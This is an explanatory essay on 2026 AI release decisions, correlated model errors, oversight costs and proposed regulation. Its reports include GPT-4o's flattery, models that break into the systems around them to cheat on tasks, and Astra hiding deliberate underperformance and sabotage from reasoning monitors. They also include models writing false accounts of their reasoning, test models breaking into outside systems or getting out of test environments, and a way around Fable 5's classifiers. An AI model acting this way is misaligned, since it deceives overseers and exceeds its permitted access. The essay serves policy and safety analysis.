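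Staged release would have prevented most of the damage. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It didn't do this with the files describing new attacks, because it wanted customers to have them quickly. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have received the new protection an hour later. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too.

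For GPT-4o, staged release would have helped less. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a first stage, and the results encouraged the company to continue. Flattery is harder to detect than a computer crash, which is obvious within minutes, because flattered users look satisfied. A staged release limits the harm only if the developer measures something that reveals the fault while the group is still small.

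### Different models often make the same mistakes

A company could try to avoid shared faults by using several developers' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

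Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With each firm using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, and if all the firms had used the same model, it would have been 75%. (Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable.)

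Some wrong answers are common among models in general, so some agreement between any two models is expected. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this by comparing each pair's agreement on wrong answers with how often the other models chose those answers. They measured how different 38 models were by compressing pairs of their written answers together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. Across ten sets of test questions, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Choosing dissimilar models therefore helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

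Comparing models two at a time also understates the risk that they all fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all the models failed the same 17 (5.2%). A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs predicts about 2%. The answer key may be wrong for a few of the 17 problems. Multiple-choice tests can hide the problem of shared failure because some model usually guesses correctly. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the choices, all the models failed the same ten.

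Letting models vote can give worse results than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it because the models that were wrong tended to give the same answer.

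The same weakness affects models that check other models' work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen as 71% correct, though it had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test. The same Qwen judge marked a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, though it had scored 51%.

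### A correction reaches every copy too

Copying spreads corrections as quickly as faults, so one correction can remove a mistake from every copy. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour overnight with new instructions, whereas a company with 1,000 sycophantic employees would have to retrain them one at a time, and some would slip back into the habit. If ten employees each made a different mistake, they would also need ten corrections. A model could therefore become much more reliable than a human workforce over time, as long as somebody finds its faults before they do serious harm.

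Heavy use helps reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a million answers would appear about 2,600 times a day at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume. An employee who answers 100 questions a day would make that mistake about once in a 40-year career, so nobody would see a pattern. Investigators can also test any copy of the model to reproduce the fault, but they can't recreate the exact conditions that led an employee to make a mistake.

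However, each correction is another update that reaches everyone, so it can spread a new fault. OpenAI had meant the sycophantic version to be an improvement, and CrowdStrike's file was supposed to protect the computers it crashed. Going back to a version that has already worked for weeks, as OpenAI did, is safer than rushing out a new one, though the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for its users.

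### Testing the model and checking its work

Copying makes some kinds of oversight much cheaper per task and leaves others as expensive as before:

| Check | When somebody has to pay for it |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, expert testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Once for each version |
| A trial with a small group of users | Once for each version |
| Testing the model with a company's own instructions, data and software | Once for each company and version |
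| Reviewing a random sample of finished work | Regularly, but the sample hardly has to grow with use |
| Having a person or a second model check each answer | For every task |
| Investigating complaints and repairing damage | More often as use grows |

Suppose that testing a model costs $10 million and a person can check one piece of its work for $2.

| Tasks | Testing the model once | Checking every task | Checking one task in 100 |
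|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 million | $2 million | $20,000 |
| 1 billion | $10 million | $2 billion | $20 million |

Testing costs $10 a task when spread over a million tasks, compared with $2 for checking each one. Over a billion tasks, testing costs one cent a task, while checking still costs $2. A company with many copies therefore has a strong reason to rely on testing and stop checking each task, though the developer may not have enough reason to pay for thorough testing. Testing also has to be repeated for each new version, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

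A company can cheaply estimate how often a model goes wrong by checking a random sample of its tasks. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, it has to check roughly 9,500 tasks, whether the model's copies do a million or a billion. At $2 per check, that costs $19,000. But sampling only measures how common errors are. To stop a particular wrong payment or dangerous piece of medical advice, somebody has to check that task before the answer takes effect.

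Rare faults make testing more expensive as use grows. If a model passes 10,000 representative tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a firm handling 1,000 cases a day would see a failure about every three days, and a service handling 2.6 billion messages a day would see about 780,000 failures daily. A developer that wants to keep total failures constant as its customers multiply has to run more tests, even though the model hasn't changed.

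Having a second model check each task could cost far less than paying a person. At two cents a check, checking a billion tasks would cost $20 million. If the first model gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 10 million errors. A checker that misses one error in ten would let 1 million through, but a copy of the same model might be prone to most of the same mistakes and miss eight in ten, letting 8 million through. A checker from another developer should do better, though according to Kim and colleagues' results it will still share some of the mistakes. Companies therefore still need people to approve work where an error is expensive and hard to reverse, and the cost of paying them rises with every such task the copies take on.

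## Claude Mythos and the incentive to release before oversight is ready

A developer that has tested a model and still has doubts can release it anyway or hold it back and keep checking. Anthropic faced this choice in 2026 with Claude Mythos, as did OpenAI with Astra. Both models could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them, so a mistake could have done much more damage than GPT-4o's flattery. Both companies held their models back, but only for weeks.

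### From 50 organisations to the public

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

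Attackers could have used the model to find the same flaws, so Anthropic didn't offer it to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This let them repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Before selling such a model widely, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output.

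On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners. The two differ in their safeguards, especially classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch and deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. Government agencies, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement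 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

The safeguards may therefore have become good enough by 9 June. But neither announcement defines how good they had to be, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic met its standard or lowered it.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic says the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite the safeguards. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than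 before. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

A developer can lose customers by making a model too cautious as well as by releasing it late. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because it interrupted their work so often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released new versions on 1 September with lower costs and changed safeguards.

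### OpenAI's four weeks

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

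By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models given hard or impossible tasks could cheat by breaking into the systems around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

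OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI sold a restricted version to the public and gave a fuller one to people it trusted, keeping the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

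However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and Astra was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these cases.

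OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about ten weeks after the first. The new model was stronger, but one of OpenAI's main methods of oversight was becoming less effective. The system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors.

### Why the money already spent is not the reason

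A developer that wants the highest profit should ignore money it has already spent when deciding whether to release a model early. Yet people sometimes explain early releases by the cost of development. For example, TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* attributes the model's release to the "years of research and big bets" behind it.

Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train. It will earn $3 billion after running costs if the developer releases it today, or $2.8 billion if the developer waits a month. Waiting would therefore reduce the profit from $2 billion to $1.8 billion. If training had cost $2.5 billion, waiting would reduce the profit from $500 million to $300 million, which is the same $200 million reduction.

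Training cost matters before the developer spends it. If the model above cost $2.9 billion to train, a one-month wait would turn a profit of $100 million into a loss of $100 million. A developer that expected the wait might never train the model. Long checks can reduce the number of models this way, even though the training cost is no reason to rush the release of one that already exists. Training cost can also matter to a company that needs revenue from one model to pay for the next, but Anthropic still had $131 billion of its investors' money.

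Several other things do make waiting expensive, including the short life of a model. If a better model will overtake it after 17 weeks, a four-week delay removes almost a quarter of its time on sale. For a medicine with ten years of patent protection left, the same delay removes less than 1% of the protected period.

Rivals can take customers while a company delays a release. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude early in 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors for the companies' decision to keep building.

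Commitments to pay for chips also make it more expensive to delay a release, because a company that can't return its chips loses all of the delayed revenue, not just the profit on it, unless it can use the chips for something else. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months from October 2026 come to about $1.3 billion a week. While chips are scarce, it can use spare ones for research or to run older models, so these commitments would give it a much stronger incentive to release early in a glut.

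OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes their attempts to reassure investors and governments at the same time. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares, so each dollar off the price would have cost it about $800 million. It isn't obvious whether this encouraged or discouraged an early release, since either a delay or a disaster could worry investors.

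### What a week's delay costs

Models less than six months old brought in about 80% of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or just over $1 billion a week. This is an upper limit on the revenue lost from a week's delay, because it assumes that customers would have bought nothing in place of the new models.

Anthropic's history suggests the true figure is much lower. Between April and June, the public could use a Mythos-class model for only three days, from the launch of Fable 5 to the government's order. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the previous quarter, to about $11.6 billion, so customers were evidently willing to spend a lot on its weaker models.

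Fable 5 was on sale throughout the next quarter, and revenue rose by $5.4 billion. If Fable 5 was responsible for the whole increase, it added about $400 million a week. Some of the increase must have come from other models, such as Opus 5, and from growth that would have happened anyway. But revenue might have fallen without Fable 5 if rivals had released something better, in which case Fable 5 was worth more than $400 million a week.

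The shortage of chips also made it cheaper to hold Mythos back, because chips that weren't running Mythos in April and May could run other models for paying customers. Fable 5 cost customers twice as much as Anthropic's previous main model, Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Even at that price, Anthropic couldn't meet demand, and AI World reports that the company cited limited capacity when it planned to charge subscribers extra.

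### Profit lost and harm prevented

A developer that cares only about profit should wait another week if

b × Δp × D > L

Here Δp is how much a week of further checks lowers the chance of a disaster, D is the damage the disaster would do, b is the share of that damage the developer would bear, and L is the profit it loses by waiting.

Suppose waiting costs $400 million a week and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The first week of checks lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and each later week lowers it by half as much as the week before.

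| Week of waiting | Fall in the chance of disaster | Harm prevented | Developer's saving if it bears half the harm | Developer's saving if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 percentage point | $1 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Second | 0.5 points | $500 million | $250 million | $50 million |
| Third | 0.25 points | $250 million | $125 million | $25 million |

A developer that had to pay for all the damage would wait two weeks, because a third week would cost $400 million and prevent less than that in damage. With the same danger and the same checks, it would wait only one week if it had to pay for half the damage, and would release the model immediately if it had to pay for a tenth.

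The best wait for society may not be two weeks either, because customers lose something when they can't use a better model. If they lose $200 million a week on top of the developer's loss, the best wait is one week. But some of the developer's $400 million may go to a rival, and that part isn't a loss to society.

Developers bear only part of the harm because a company can't pay out more than it has. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover all of a $100 billion disaster but only 13% of a $1 trillion one, so the incentive to wait is weakest for the worst disasters. Victims may also fail to prove which model harmed them. A small, visible fault may cost the developer more than the harm it causes, since one bad answer can lose a customer for years. Companies therefore have much stronger commercial reasons to fix many ordinary faults than to prevent a rare catastrophe.

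Nobody knows Δp for a real model. A company under pressure can easily persuade itself that another week of tests would find nothing, and nobody can show that it is mistaken until something goes wrong.

### When a rival is about to release a similar model

Competition also lowers the benefit of waiting. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next week, holding yours back prevents only one week of danger. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI warned about Astra's abilities two months later.

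Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

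If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each team chooses

safety = μ/(n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. To see why, consider a team that cuts its safety slightly below everyone else's. It becomes more likely to win, which matters more the greater its enmity, but its AI is less likely to be safe if it does win. The formula gives the point at which the two effects balance.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Chance of disaster |
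|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

In the last row, differences in skill are so large that cutting safety seldom changes who wins, so neither team does it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's skill. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut safety than one that has to guess.

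The model assumes one race with one winner, but AI companies overtake each other every few months. They also don't always match their least cautious rival. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said on 14 August 2026, a week after OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra, that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI nevertheless held Astra back for almost three more weeks. The model still explains why a company may sincerely want more safety but not choose it alone.

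The model also helps explain a common defence of AI companies, that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, so it is better if a careful developer does. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether this justifies building it, but argues that a company that uses the defence has a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances. In the model, that would mean reducing the number of teams, their enmity or the reward for coming first. A company that says it races only because others do should support rules that would slow every developer, including itself.

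### The case for releasing early

Delaying a release can also harm people, as it did with HIV drugs. Scientists at Anthropic used Mythos 5 to design proteins about ten times faster, according to eWeek, and a delay keeps such uses from everyone else. Defenders also need access to a model that can hack. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need the most advanced tools, far more than it could vet one at a time.

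More access to the model doesn't automatically mean more software gets fixed. Anthropic wrote in June that the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws. Attackers who use the same model need only one unfixed flaw, and a company that already has 500 doesn't become safer by finding another 500.

A developer also learns from how people use a model after release. The government heard about the Amazon researchers' technique within three days of Fable 5's launch, although testers had spent thousands of hours on the model beforehand. A developer learns less about misuse from a preview for trusted partners, because they are the people least likely to attempt it. Since July, Anthropic has invited outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and it has planned a team to watch for the most serious reports at all hours.

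Learning from use works well for faults that appear early and do limited damage. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) for slow adoption when the harm could be irreversible. In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it won't be able to go back. People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so it is best to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

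Surprisingly, they find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. Faster progress increases the benefits, but it also increases the possible damage while people are still finding out whether the technology is dangerous. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. A tax on its use helps, but a single rate for every industry usually isn't enough, because the same technology may be harmless in one industry and dangerous in another.

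Anthropic's releases partly follow this advice. About 50 organisations had access in April and about 200 in early June, and the most dangerous abilities remained restricted after that. But the general public got access one week after the expansion to 200 organisations, which left little time to learn from the larger group.

### How ready oversight was

The evidence on misuse is fairly encouraging. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Misalignment, where the model itself pursues aims its developer doesn't want, is a harder problem because the tester can't assume the model is cooperating.

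In August Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) covering its models as of 15 July. The report argued that the models were unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that Anthropic would probably have noticed severe hidden misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage from any misalignment it had missed.

METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out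 of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that reassurance weakens with every release. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

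METR later got much more access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the July models posed low risk, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't easily judge this for themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep that evidence from other AI developers, which is a reasonable commercial concern, but it shows that competition can weaken public oversight as well as shorten tests.

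Staff at both companies were more worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the monitors.

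These sources were mostly anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI's published results with Astra make the claim about hidden reasoning more credible, at least as something advanced models can do. Both companies told Axios they might slow down. OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

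### Copies that never leave the laboratory

Some employees in Mills's article proposed keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. This would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but the companies would still run many copies for their own work. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic already uses at least one such model. Its August report described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, as somewhat more useful than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used both models heavily for programming, long tasks and producing training data. A fault in Model 2 could therefore affect later models that Anthropic sells.

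Rules that apply when a company sells a model don't cover one that it only uses internally. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own software the day training ends, whereas a drug company can't treat patients with an unapproved drug just because it made the drug. Each internal copy of the model has the same weights as a copy that a customer rents, and can do the same kinds of damage.

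Copies inside a laboratory may be more dangerous than those customers use. They often have access to the developer's code, its research and the weights of other models, and developers sometimes test models with the usual safeguards switched off. Models under test at both companies have broken into outside organisations' systems, as Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In its August report, Anthropic judges that known or situation-dependent misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through its own.

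A developer that delays internal use of a model loses research time rather than customers. If the model would help it build the next one sooner, waiting could hurt the developer as much as delaying a release. Holding back a release also frees chips to run more copies internally, so a rule that only delays sales could increase internal use, which it doesn't cover.

OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before employees use it, and monitors everything that Astra-class models do internally. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. These checks are voluntary, and the company that wants to use the model decides whether it has passed.

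### Proposed rules

Each of the main proposals changes a different part of the decision to wait or release:

| Proposal | Effect on the developer's choice | Does it reach copies inside a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits on capability | Waiting loses fewer customers, because rivals wait too | Yes, if the limit applies from training onwards |
| Approval before release | A regulator makes the decision | No, unless the rule also covers internal use |
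| Liability for harm to others | The developer bears more of the harm | Yes |
| The European Union's powers | A bad release can lead to a fine or a loss of sales | Disputed |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while, as Mills reports. Companies would show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An agreement would address the race directly only if the companies could check that nobody was cheating, and it would not bind any developer that refused to sign.

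Requiring approval before release works even if the developer bears none of the harm, because the developer no longer decides whether to release the model. US Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require such approval for advanced models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The shutdown of Fable 5 shows what can happen without a settled procedure. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that gave no details of the government's concern. It complied, but called for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives also want fixed rules rather than case-by-case decisions, though one founder warned that companies would train models to pass whatever tests the rules specified.

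Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is hard to prove before release, when nobody has used the model yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the bill was better than no new law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

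Liability would raise b, the developer's share of the harm. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. In the earlier example, raising b from a tenth to a half would make the developer wait one week instead of releasing immediately. A regulator wouldn't need to estimate Δp, because the developer, who knows most about the model, would have a reason to estimate it honestly. But liability can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it works badly for the largest disasters unless the law also requires insurance. Insurers are wary of losses that hit all their clients at once, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

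The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or five weeks of the extra revenue that Fable 5 might have brought in. A company that expected to avoid a long delay might risk that fine, so the power to stop sales is probably the stronger threat. In December Reuters reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would put such tests outside the Commission's authority.

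The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models long before release. They would see copies like Model 2 at work and, unlike METR, might not need the company's permission to report what they found. None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026.
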